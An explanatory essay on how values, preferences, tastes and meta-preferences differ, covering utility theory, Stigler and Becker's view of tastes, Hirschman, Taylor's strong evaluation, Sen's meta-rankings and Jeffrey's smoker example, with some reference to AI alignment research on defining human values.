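# Values, preferences and meta-preferences: how they differ, and whether only meta-preferences are values

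## The terms and the questions in dispute

A preference ranks one thing above another, as when someone prefers tea to coffee. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as a smoker's preference not to want cigarettes. "Value" is the loosest of the three terms. People apply it to honesty and freedom, to a friendship, and sometimes to little more than a liking. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people would want) all use the word but disagree about what it refers to. Some hold that a person's values are simply their preferences. Others reserve the word for meta-preferences, beliefs about what is good, emotional attachments, or whatever in a person gives rise to their preferences.

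### Preferences and utility functions

Economists and decision theorists have given "preference" a more exact meaning than any related term has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. It is subjective, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, which doesn't refer to an agent, and comparative, unlike "good" or "desired", which apply to one item at a time.

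Logicians usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that a person considers A at least as good as B. They use it to define strict preference and indifference. The person strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold.

Two further conditions turn separate comparisons into an ordering. Completeness requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Real people violate both. Someone may be unable to say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, and more reflection may not help. This differs from indifference, where a person has compared the options and ranks them equally. Transitivity can fail with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each holding one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who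 cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

Many economists nonetheless treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and the best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost.

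A utility function u represents a preference ordering by assigning a number to every option, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, and u(A) = u(B) exactly when the person is indifferent between them. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive, and even then a few unusual orderings have none.

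Decision theorists use gambles to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose they assign 1 to tea and 0 to water. If the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, coffee gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The differences between the numbers now represent how strongly the person prefers one drink to another, though the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary.

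Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. It now represents only a ranking, and a utility function doesn't show whether someone ranks a truthful answer above a lie out of principle, habit or fear of getting caught. The ranking may also reflect more considerations than the everyday word "prefer" suggests. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are and should be total, meaning they take every consideration into account. A diner who likes the beef better but orders the lentils on principle prefers the beef in the everyday sense and the lentils in Hausman's.

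### What people choose and what they report

A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for someone if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y.

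A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. Erna, a dinner guest, sees that the last piece of fruit in the basket is an apple, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. The simple rule therefore ranks the apple at least as high as nothing when there is an orange, and nothing at least as high as the apple when there isn't, which implies that she is indifferent between them. But she does want the apple, and leaves it only because she doesn't want to be the guest who takes the last piece of fruit.

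People also have preferences that they never get to act on, such as which prize they would like to win in a lottery. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that observers have little evidence of what people prefer in emergencies and other rare situations, and that people with an addiction choose things that harm them. Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable", though Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have contested parts of his position. Asking people what they prefer avoids some of these problems, but the results depend heavily on how candid they are and how well they know themselves.

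### Desires, tastes, ends and means

A desire inclines a person towards something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she will make herself a cup, feel the lack of one until she does, enjoy the thought of it, and find her mind going back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is essential. On the most widely held theory, it is the tendency to act, so to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Nora can want tea without ranking it against anything else, but desires vary in strength, and one can often infer a ranking from their strengths.

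A taste is a liking that people usually don't defend or expect others to share, such as a fondness for a particular flavour or for brass bands.

People want some things for their own sake (an intrinsic desire) and others as a means to something else (an instrumental desire), and they can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to do well both for her own sake and because he would lose sleep if she did badly. Someone who wants to be honest may for that reason want to tell a cashier about an undercharge. Speaking up is itself an honest act rather than a means to honesty, and philosophers call this third kind of desire a realizer desire. Philosophers also commonly distinguish valuing a thing for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else, and Tenen notes that one can value the same thing in both ways.

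### Three meanings of "values"

The plural noun "values" has three meanings. It can refer to a person's attitudes of valuing, to the things the person values (as in "her values are honesty and loyalty"), or to what is worth valuing whether or not anybody values it.

Valuing a thing is different from believing it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a reader is convinced that the Icelandic sagas are great literature but has no emotional investment in them. Kubala argues that a person can also value something without believing it valuable. A viewer may look forward to a trashy television show, feel sad when the network cancels it, think the sadness appropriate, and still deny that the show is any good. Svavarsdóttir's *Having Value and Being Worth Valuing* (2014) treats it as a conceptual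 truth that what has value is worth valuing. This does not imply that everything people value is valuable, and it allows for valuable things that nobody yet values.

The dispute over preferences and meta-preferences is mainly about the attitude of valuing, as is most of what follows. One can take a side without settling whether anything is valuable independently of what people think. Gabriel draws a similar distinction, arguing that whatever the truth about value, designers would in practice have to align an AI system with some set of beliefs about value.

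Even when "value" refers to an attitude, it can mean either a rating or the standard behind it. Robin M. Williams draws this distinction in *Values*, an encyclopedia entry for social scientists. "Industrialized countries place a high value on formal education" describes how highly people rate education, while "Education is good because it increases economic efficiency" gives a standard by which they rate it. Williams thinks social scientists are usually interested in the standard.

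### Four cases

Much of the argument turns on a few ordinary examples, and four of them will recur.

A woman prefers pistachio ice cream to vanilla, and her preference is stable and sincere. It is also a taste, since she has no argument for it, doesn't mind that her brother likes vanilla, and wouldn't feel she had betrayed anything if she came to like vanilla better. It sounds odd to call pistachio one of her values, but it is hard to say why.

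A smoker wants cigarettes but says he wishes he did not. His purchases reveal a preference for smoking, while his wish to be rid of the craving is a second-order desire, which is a desire about his own desires. Most people would hesitate to say that he values smoking, even though he does it twenty times a day.

A mother who loves her child wants the child to flourish for the child's own sake, and this wish shapes where she lives, how she spends her money and what she worries about. She may never have asked herself whether she wants to love her child, but the child is as clear an example as any of something a person values.

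The last case is a commitment to honesty. A man who values honesty applies a standard to situations he has not met yet, rather than only ranking one truthful remark above one lie. He probably expects others to meet the standard too, and he feels ashamed when he falls short, which may be fairly often. He cannot work out exactly what to do from the commitment alone. Williams observes that "Be honest" looks like a rule but gives no real guidance until one knows which behaviour counts as honest in the circumstances.

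### The questions

In *A Rose by Any Name?*, a review of psychological work on values, Rohan (2000) describes inconsistent definitions as "epidemic" in the field. The lists that writers offer in place of a definition support this. Williams's list includes interests, pleasures, likes, preferences, duties, moral obligations and desires, among other things.

A more recent list comes from AI alignment. Gordon Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) set out to find what structure human values have, so that one could model anybody's, whatever their content. Its loose gloss on "values" is "stuff people care about". By the word Worley means the cluster that people also point at with "value, preference, affinity, taste, aesthetic, intention, and axiology". (An affinity is a liking or a sense of kinship; an axiology is a theory of what is good.)

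The list is a fair report of how people talk, but it is odd as a description of one thing, because an intention commits a person to doing something, a taste commits nobody to anything, and an axiology may never motivate the person who holds it. The seven words might name one attitude, or seven attitudes that happen to occur together. This raises three questions.

Philosophers sometimes group wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin and aiming at world conquest together as "pro attitudes", and they disagree about whether these are all one kind of mental state. The identity view holds that at least values and preferences are the same kind of thing. The pistachio eater ranks one flavour above another, the honest man ranks truthful dealings above deceitful ones, and a utility function represents both rankings in the same way. Anyone who rejects this view has to explain what the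 honest man has that the pistachio eater lacks.

One dispute is whether values produce preferences. When the mother prefers a flat near the school to a larger one across town, her love for the child seems to lie behind the preference rather than to be one more item in the ranking. The generative view treats such cases as typical. "Lie behind" could mean that the love causes the preference or that it gives her a reason for it, and both readings have defenders. Worley's theory is causal, since it treats values as the inputs to the process that makes a person's decisions.

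One question in dispute is whether only meta-preferences are values. The smoker's case makes this view appealing, because what he values seems to follow his wish about his desires and not his desire for a cigarette. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* credits the philosopher David Lewis with a closely related idea, that to value something is to desire to desire it. The mother's case is harder to fit with this view, since her love does not seem to need a second attitude approving it.

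A person can answer yes to more than one of these questions. If the smoker's wish to be free of the craving slowly changes what he wants, a meta-preference has produced a preference. Someone who takes values to be the sources of preferences could then count that wish among his values without holding that every value is a meta-preference. The identity view is harder to combine with the claim that only meta-preferences are values, because if every preference is a value, then so is the preference for pistachio, which is not a meta-preference.

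## Are tastes, preferences and values one kind of thing?

On the identity view, the honest man and the pistachio eater have the same kind of attitude. They differ in what they prefer and in what else they want.

### "Moral" as a label

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, regards values, preferences and morals as the same thing at the object level, meaning the level of attitudes to the world rather than to one's own attitudes. All of them express that some state of the world or course of action is better than another. He treats enjoyment in much the same way, since people enjoy some states of the world more than others.

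Armstrong accepts that people distinguish their values from their preferences. They see their values and morals as fundamental, bound up with who they are and binding on everybody, and their preferences as more personal and accidental. He thinks they make this distinction through their meta-preferences. In *"Moral" as a preference label*, he answers people who asked whether a method for combining someone's preferences should give a preference for Abba over Beethoven, or avocado over sausages, as much weight as one for human rights. He says it should not, but that its designer shouldn't hand-code the difference either. People already label some of their preferences "moral" and want those to count for more than the merely selfish ones, though how much more varies from person to person.

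On the identity view, then, the honest man differs from the pistachio eater in having a preference about a preference. He prefers to deal truthfully and also wants that preference to override others when honesty is inconvenient, while she has no comparable wish about ice cream.

Armstrong first writes that people believe moral preferences should have priority, then corrects "belief" to "meta-preference". If the honest man believes that honesty matters more than convenience, his belief could be false, and a sceptic can dispute it. But if he only wants honesty to take priority, the sceptic can dislike what he wants but has no claim to refute. The correction keeps everything within one kind of attitude, and it is the step that critics of the identity view are most likely to reject.

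The proposal is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to define "moral" in advance. Armstrong points out that many people have nearly moral preferences about popular culture, and that "everyone should know their own history" could be classed as moral or not. He wants a method that gives nearly the same results however such cases are labelled. A reader suggests in a comment on the piece that moral preferences do have their own subject, since many of them concern how to combine what different people want. Freedom of speech, for instance, is partly a rule for what happens when one person wants to say something that another doesn't want said. An identity theorist can agree, because a preference about how to settle such conflicts is still a preference.

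### Tastes in economics

Economists merged these categories long ago, mostly for reasons of method. Rosenberg writes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that economic theory calls tastes "preferences", and that tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

The title of Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes". People usually take the maxim to mean that a dispute is over once it comes down to a difference in tastes. On that reading, one can criticise people for satisfying their desires inefficiently but not for having them, and even a taste for arson calls for punishment rather than persuasion. Stigler and Becker prefer another reading, on which nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains. Both will still be there next year,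 and both are the same for everyone. On their view, an economist who sees two people behave differently should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes rather than conclude that their tastes differ.

Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say that his taste stays the same. They give him a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation he enjoys and Z is everything else. He cannot buy appreciation in a shop. He produces it from listening time t and a stock of "music capital" S, which is the skill and familiarity he has built up by listening:

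M = M(t, S), where S rises with past M

The cost to him of one more unit of appreciation, its "shadow price", is

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of his time, MP is the extra appreciation he gets from another hour, and A is the value of the time he will save later because listening now adds to his capital. Suppose an hour is worth $20 to him. If he gets two units of appreciation from an hour as a novice and four as a practised listener, the cost of each unit falls from $10 less A to $5 less A. Because appreciation becomes cheaper with practice, he consumes more of it.

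With heroin, by contrast, past euphoria reduces the user's stock of capital, so he needs more of the drug each time to produce the same euphoria. If his demand for euphoria falls only a little as it becomes more expensive, he will use more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker treat habits, advertising and fashion similarly. For example, a jewellery advertisement leads buyers to believe that a necklace will bring them more prestige, which makes prestige seem cheaper but doesn't make anyone want it more.

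Stigler and Becker concede that they cannot prove any of this directly, and ask economists to judge it by its usefulness. It is also hard to disprove, since an economist can always attribute a change in behaviour to some unobserved stock of capital. The model can explain why the smoker smokes more than he used to, but it has no term for his wish not to want cigarettes. Stigler and Becker call an addiction "harmful" only in the sense that past consumption runs down the capital. They add that a user who foresees all the consequences and takes heroin anyway is better off, by his own utility function, than if somebody stopped him.

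Twenty years earlier, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker had described employers with a "taste for discrimination", who would give up income to avoid hiring members of some group. He measured this taste with a discrimination coefficient d. If the wage is w, the employer acts as if a worker from the disliked group cost w(1 + d). At a wage of $20 an hour and a d of 0.25, the employer acts as if that worker cost $25 an hour, and will pay someone outside the group up to that amount instead. The theory allows d to differ between employers, which is in tension with Becker's later claim, made with George Stigler, that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behaviour.

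Economists who study law have since treated moral convictions in the same way. *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics* (Cserne, 2019) quotes Steven Shavell's view that moral beliefs "constitute tastes the satisfaction of which raises individuals' welfare". Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein want US agencies to count moral concern in their cost-benefit analyses, so that the benefit of protecting dolphins would include what people would pay because they think it right to protect them. Posner and Sunstein would leave out racist preferences, on the ground that counting them would be illegal and perhaps unconstitutional. They needed a legal reason for this exclusion because a racist may be willing to pay as much as someone who wants to protect dolphins.

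Cserne sees advantages in such spare models. Rational self-interest describes professional traders fairly well and is a convenient starting point for explaining behaviour, and people who design institutions are wise not to count on virtue. These are reasons to model values as tastes, but one can accept them all without thinking that values are tastes.

### Hirschman on arguing about tastes

In *Against Parsimony*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1985) attacks this style of economics as too simple-minded. He begins with the same Latin maxim, which he treats as close to a definition of a taste as a preference that people don't argue about. Once someone argues about a preference, with others or with herself, it becomes a value rather than a taste.

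He then looks at how preferences change. Some changes involve no reflection, as when a shopper gets bored with apples and buys pears. Others follow a struggle in which a person forms a meta-preference that conflicts with her choices (Hirschman offers a test for whether she has one) and eventually chooses differently. Bianchi (2016) explains in *Shifting Values* that Hirschman sees this reflective kind of change as a change in values, not simply a response to a change in prices. Values can therefore be disputed (*de valoribus est disputandum*). Hirschman thinks disappointment sets off the struggle, while Bianchi also finds other sources of conflict, some intellectual and some emotional.

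Hirschman uses Becker's phrase "taste for discrimination" to show what goes wrong when tastes and values aren't distinguished. The phrase treats an employer's hostility to black workers as the same kind of thing as a liking for pears. It then seems natural to fight discrimination by making it too expensive for employers, for example with fines. That may well work, but anyone who thinks only in those terms will overlook that people also give up such attitudes by arguing about them and becoming ashamed of them.

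Becker has a partial defence, because his theory describes how a given d affects wages and hiring, and d could fall for any reason, including a good argument. But this defence isn't available to anyone who also accepts the 1977 paper's rule that economists should explain all changes in behaviour by prices and incomes. They would have to say that an employer persuaded by an argument had learned something that changed his costs.

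*“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) reports that experiments broadly support many of Hirschman's complications, in particular that people's preferences change when they reflect. Treating values as tastes may also affect how people behave. Cserne cites evidence that economics students are less willing than other students to cooperate and to contribute to a common fund, although this may partly reflect who chooses to study economics. He also quotes two legal scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote in 1982 that managers should break economic regulations when it is profitable, because the penalty measures how much Congress wants firms to give up to comply. This advice ignores the attitude of a manager who thinks she ought to obey the law. None of this evidence settles whether that attitude is something other than a strong preference for obeying.

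### Weak and strong evaluation

Hirschman's distinction depends on whether people argue about a preference, while the philosopher Charles Taylor's depends on how a person judges her own wants. In *What Is Human Agency?* he takes up Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires, and adds that they can evaluate a desire in two ways. In weak evaluation, a person asks which option she wants more, or how to fit several wants together. For example, a hungry man who also wants to swim puts off lunch so he can do both, without thinking either desire worthier than the other. In strong evaluation, a person ranks the desires themselves as noble or base, profound or superficial, worthy or unworthy.

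Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with a day at the beach. Someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream goes by what she feels like. If she sees a child drowning while she is eating it, she regards saving a life as worthier, so she doesn't weigh the pleasure of the ice cream against the urge to help. If she feels like strawberry tomorrow, it won't matter to her that she liked vanilla today, but if she stopped caring whether people drown, she could not excuse it by saying that she didn't feel like it today. People would think her, in Taylor's words, "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse", and presumably she would too, if she were still able to see it.

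This explains fairly well why it sounds odd to call pistachio one of somebody's values, but an identity theorist can describe the same facts in terms of preferences. The bather now prefers to go on caring about drowning people, whatever she wants later, and has no such preference about vanilla, which accounts for the shrug. But Taylor also claims that people experience strong evaluations as true. The bather thinks a drowning child would be worth saving even if she stopped wanting to save anyone. Taylor came to regret the word "evaluation" because it suggests that people create values by evaluating. On this point he disagrees with Armstrong, who replaced the belief that moral preferences matter more with a wish that they should count for more.

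The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubts that anyone can clearly separate weak from strong evaluation. If strong evaluation only requires judging one's desires as better or worse, he objects, then someone convinced that her fashions or social class are superior is a strong evaluator too. Meijer replies that Taylor intended this, since his distinction covers aesthetic and other standards as well as moral ones. That seems right, since people do speak of a snob's values.

 

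What a preference is about doesn't determine whether it is a taste or a value. One woman may choose a coat because she feels like wearing it, and another may choose the same coat because she thinks cheaper ones are beneath her.

### Hard cases for arguability

Hirschman's criterion is the simpler of the two to apply, but some ordinary examples don't fit it. People argue about films and wine, often more energetically than about morals, and most of them would still call these matters of taste. Hirschman could reply that a wine lover who argues for dry Riesling has made it one of her values, but that is implausible. A better reply might be that she is arguing about how good the wine is, not about whether to like it. Two friends can agree that a film is a masterpiece even if one of them has no wish to see it again. But then the criterion separates judgements from likings, and it is no longer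 clear that it separates values from tastes.

People also try to change their tastes, and give reasons for doing so. The Common Reader, a literary blog, argues that people can have meta-preferences in any domain, and that someone who has felt the superiority of *King Lear* will get much more out of Shakespeare's less appealing plays. A reader who perseveres with those plays is trying to change a taste for a reason, as Hirschman thought people did with their values.

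The mother's love for her child causes the opposite problem, because the criterion, taken literally, makes her love a taste. She has never argued for it and would find a request for arguments strange, perhaps insulting. One can argue with her about what she does out of love, for instance whether she may use her influence to get the child a school place that another child needs more, but not about whether to love the child. If she offered to reconsider her love given a good argument, most people would think she valued the child less.

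People can plainly hold a value without ever having argued for it. In a village where everyone buries the dead with great care and nobody has ever asked why, careful burial is already a value. If a value required an actual argument, it would be only a taste until the first sceptic challenged it. A better criterion is that a value is a preference people would defend with reasons if someone challenged it. The villagers would probably talk about respect for the dead, and the pistachio eater would shrug. But this criterion favours people who are good at giving reasons, and it still doesn't help with the case of the mother.

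The last case is a woman who gives up meat because she thinks it wrong to kill animals. For a year she misses bacon. Five years later the smell makes her feel sick, and she no longer needs her principles to avoid it. Has her value turned into a taste? Bull, in *Slavery and the Multiple Self*, reports Taylor's view that moral reactions differ from gut reactions such as nausea because people can question, explain and correct them. This suggests that she has two attitudes. Suppose someone offers her meat grown from cells, for which nobody killed an animal. Her moral objection lapses, but she may feel as sick as ever. Arguability helps to distinguish the two attitudes by what would change each one. An identity theorist will answer that she has two preferences with different objects, one against killing animals and one against eating meat.

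### Real value in ice cream

Taylor and Hirschman both treat a preference for an ice cream flavour as a mere taste. Kirwin's *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (2023) questions even that. Value realists think that valuable things are valuable in themselves, whatever anyone's attitude to them. Most realists make an exception for personal likings, and Thomas Nagel thought that one would have to be "dotty" not to. If a flavour's value did not depend on people's attitudes, it seems that people with different favourites could not both be right about it.

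Kirwin compares people with different tastes to people with different expertise who walk into the same study. A janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist sees a rare orchid from Borneo, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. All of these things are really there. In the same way, the woman who loves pistachio and her brother who loves vanilla may each be good at appreciating a different flavour, and both flavours are good. Someone who dislikes all ice cream is missing something but, like a colour-blind person, has made no mistake and deserves no blame.

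Part of the case for this rests on the experience of acquiring a taste. When Kirwin came to like Mark Rothko's paintings, they seemed always to have had a depth and luminosity that Kirwin had failed to see. Whisky at first tasted like paint stripper, and words such as "peaty" and "smoky" began to make sense only with practice. Kirwin also describes losing a taste for European art-house films, and regards the crime dramas that replaced them as a step down. This suggests that people don't just approve of whatever they currently like.

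Kirwin also suggests that people say "I just do" when asked why they like an ice cream flavour partly because they have no custom of discussing ice cream the way whisky drinkers discuss whisky. If so, when someone can't say why she likes pistachio, the reason may be her limited vocabulary more than the kind of attitude she has.

Kirwin claims to have shown only that differences in taste are no objection to realism, not that realism is true. The experience of learning to like something doesn't favour realism much either. Stigler and Becker would say that the whisky drinker had built up capital and now gets more out of each glass. They and Kirwin agree that she has acquired a skill and that calling the change an arbitrary shift in taste explains nothing, but they disagree about whether the whisky was valuable all along.

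If Kirwin is right, tastes and values are more alike than they look, but for a reason most identity theorists would not welcome. Armstrong likens values to tastes by denying that values involve a claim to truth, whereas Kirwin thinks that even tastes in ice cream involve one. Kirwin still sees a difference, and suggests that notions such as "mistake", "ought" and "blame" might distinguish moral value. They can apply to someone who puts personal loyalty above justice, but not to someone without a sweet tooth.

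### Kind or degree

The legal scholar Eyal Zamir, whom Cserne quotes, thinks preferences and judgements differ in kind. People have the final say about their own preferences, but their judgements may be sound or unsound, no matter how many others share them or how strongly. A host can choose between caviar and bananas by counting the guests who want each, but counting supporters doesn't show whether the death penalty is just.

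Cserne agrees, provided "preference" means a raw desire and not a judgement about what is best overall. This condition matters because, on Hausman's account, a preference in the economist's sense includes everything the person considers relevant, including what she thinks is right. Such a preference can be unsound, for example when it rests on a false belief about deterrence. Zamir's distinction is therefore between judgements and raw likings, and a preference in Hausman's sense can include both.

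Another possible difference in kind is that people refuse to trade some values for anything else. Someone might rank options by loyalty to her friends and consider money only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and standard utility functions cannot represent them. But they are still preferences, and few values are so strict. The honest man, for example, lapses fairly often and would probably lie to save a life.

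The other marks of a value come in degrees and don't always occur together. The mother would be horrified to lose her love for her child, but she doesn't argue for it or expect strangers to share it. The wine lover argues constantly and could give up Riesling without much distress. The villagers expect everyone to bury the dead and have never discussed why.

The identity view can explain why nobody can say where tastes stop. On this view, a value is a preference that a person protects, gives priority to or expects of others, and the more the person does this, the more readily people call the preference a value. This argument for the identity view isn't conclusive, since things of different kinds can shade into one another, as species do when they evolve. But it does mean that those who see a difference in kind must say what it is. The best candidate so far is Taylor's claim that strong evaluations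 aim at truth.

The identity view has its own difficulty, since not every preference that a person wants to win is one of her values. A woman on a diet may want her liking for salad to prevail over her liking for cake so that she can fit into a dress for a wedding. She doesn't think salad is nobler, and she would happily stop favouring it after the wedding. Like the honest man, she has a meta-preference that gives one liking priority over another, yet it would be strange to say that she values salad as he values honesty. Armstrong speaks of a class of preferences labelled "moral", "whatever that turns out to mean". To explain the difference between the dieter and the honest man, an identity theorist has to say which meta-preferences turn a preference into a value, without already relying on the idea of a value.

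## What a preference about a preference is

The dieter wants to act on her liking for salad rather than her liking for cake, and the smoker wants to lose his craving for cigarettes. Both wishes concern preferences, so both are meta-preferences, but different things would satisfy them. The dieter would be content to keep liking cake as long as she didn't eat any, while the smoker would be dissatisfied if he still craved cigarettes, even if he never smoked again.

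### Kinds of meta-preference

People sometimes want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A novelist writing about a thief might want to feel tempted to steal a stranger's watch, without wanting to steal it. She has a second-order desire but not what Harry Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. A dieter who wants her desire to lose weight to prevail over her desire to eat does have a second-order volition. So does a man who hopes his honesty will prevail over his ambition in a job interview, though he may be glad to be ambitious.

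Economists usually focus on behaviour, and Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one had it. This differs from wanting to be rid of a desire, since a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish he had no desire to. In another of Ji's examples, Amy may be upset about an outcome, because the dishes are dirty; about her husband's preference, because he chose not to wash them; or about his desires, because he washes them willingly but she knows he dislikes doing it. So people have preferences about other people's preferences as well as their own.

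People also care how they acquire their preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences of this kind "preference-change preferences" and distinguish them from preferences about what one's preferences are or will be. Someone might be glad to learn to enjoy opera through a year of listening but refuse to acquire the same enjoyment by hypnosis. The smoker's two kinds of preference can also conflict, if he wants to lose his craving but objects to every method that would work.

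Some meta-preferences are for following whichever preference one turns out to have, rather than for any particular preference. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples then too. If she had to order tomorrow's fruit now, she would order apples. But she may also want to be able to follow her tastes as they change, and ordering oranges would satisfy that wish.

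### Sen's rankings of rankings

A meta-preference can also compare whole rankings rather than single desires. The economist Amartya Sen arrived at this idea in *Rational Fools* (1977) by criticizing economists for giving each person one preference ordering and using it to represent her interests, welfare, opinion of what should be done and actual choices. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

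The distinctions matter most when people act from what Sen called commitment. A woman upset by a stranger's suffering may help him partly because she will feel better afterwards. Sen called this sympathy, and it can be part of her own welfare. But she may also help out of commitment, because she thinks she should, even though she expects to be worse off. A single ordering cannot then represent both her welfare and her choice. *Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single ordering with "a richer structure involving meta-rankings and related concepts".

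Suppose a menu offers beef, fish and lentils. There are six ways to rank them without ties:

1. lentils, fish, beef
2. lentils, beef, fish
3. fish, lentils, beef
4. fish, beef, lentils
5. beef, lentils, fish
6. beef, fish, lentils

A meta-ranking puts the rankings in order. A diner whose actual tastes are the sixth ranking may most want to have the first. She may also prefer the third to the second, because eating beef bothers her and she doesn't much care whether she ranks lentils above fish.

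Sen wanted this extra detail because nobody acts on their ideal ranking all the time. In his example, ranking A orders actions by a person's welfare, including the effects of sympathy, B by her interests without those effects, C by what she actually chooses, and M by what a given morality recommends most. Knowing only that M is best doesn't settle how A, B and C compare. If the morality places C above A, and A above B, the meta-ranking is M, C, A, B. A meta-ranking can also be incomplete, leaving some rankings uncompared.

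Sen also applied meta-rankings to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if both act unselfishly than if both act selfishly. People in experiments often act unselfishly, and some game theorists think this is because they don't understand the game. Sen suggested that the players may understand more than the theory accounts for. A player might ask which preferences she would like the other to have, and then act as if she had them herself.

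Meta-rankings need not be moral. Sen pointed out that they can express a political programme, the interests of a class, or a wish to like vegetarian food more. They can also order rankings by similarity, without expressing a wish to have any of them. To find out how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, Sen imagined asking her which rankings are closest to the one that represents her welfare. Suppose that ranking is tea, coffee, water. If she says that "coffee, tea, water" is closer to it than "tea, water, coffee", then swapping tea and coffee matters less to her than swapping coffee and water, so she prefers coffee to water more strongly than she prefers tea to coffee.

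The Swedish philosopher Sören Halldén linked the strength of a preference to the wish to keep it, in a thought experiment that Ji recounts. A patient prefers orange juice to grape juice, grape juice to water, and water to petrol. Brain surgery will leave him unable to distinguish one of two pairs, either orange juice and grape juice or water and petrol, and the surgeon asks which preference he would rather keep. He will obviously keep his preference for water over petrol. Halldén concluded that the value of preferring one thing to another depends on how far apart in value the two things are. This is plausible for the patient, but as Ji objects, it only covers preferences that a person already has and approves of. It doesn't cover the smoker, who wants a preference he lacks.

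### Jeffrey's smoker

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Preference Among Preferences* (1974) describes a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining, but would prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining to smoking.

Whether a preference can be about another preference depends on what we count as the options. Economists commonly treat them as bundles of goods, which can contain cigarettes but not a preference for cigarettes. Philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, commonly treat them as states of the world described by sentences or propositions. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition, as is "I smoke tonight", so a person can rank either against its alternatives.

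Jeffrey gave each proposition p a desirability, des(p), which is an average over the possible worlds w in which p is true:

des(p) = Σ prob(w given p) × des(w)

In words, one multiplies the probability each world would have if p were true by how good the person considers that world, and adds up the results.

Suppose a smoker is 95% likely to prefer smoking and 90% likely to act on whichever preference he has. The scores in the table are invented.

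| World | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking and smokes | 0.855 | 5 |
| Prefers smoking and abstains | 0.095 | 2 |
| Prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.045 | 8 |
| Prefers abstaining and smokes | 0.005 | 1 |

He smokes in the first and last of these worlds, whose probabilities add up to 0.86, and abstains in the other two, which add up to 0.14. So

des(smokes) = (0.855 × 5 + 0.005 × 1) / 0.86 ≈ 4.98

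des(abstains) = (0.095 × 2 + 0.045 × 8) / 0.14 ≈ 3.93

and he prefers smoking. For the preferences themselves,

des(prefers smoking) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

des(prefers abstaining) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3

and he would much rather prefer abstaining. The two results don't contradict each other, because they rank different pairs of propositions. Nor did the second calculation need any new kind of attitude. The same scores and the same formula produced both. A meta-preference can therefore be an ordinary preference with an unusual object.

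The conflict arises because abstaining is worth 2 to this man if he craves a cigarette and 8 if he doesn't. If he cared only about what he did, smoking might be worth 5 and abstaining 2 whatever he preferred. Preferring smoking would then score 4.7 as before, but preferring abstaining would score only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. He would want the preference he has, because it would make him more likely to do what he thinks is better. On this model, someone who wants different preferences must care about more than his actions, perhaps about whether he wants to do what he does, for example, or about being a certain sort of person.

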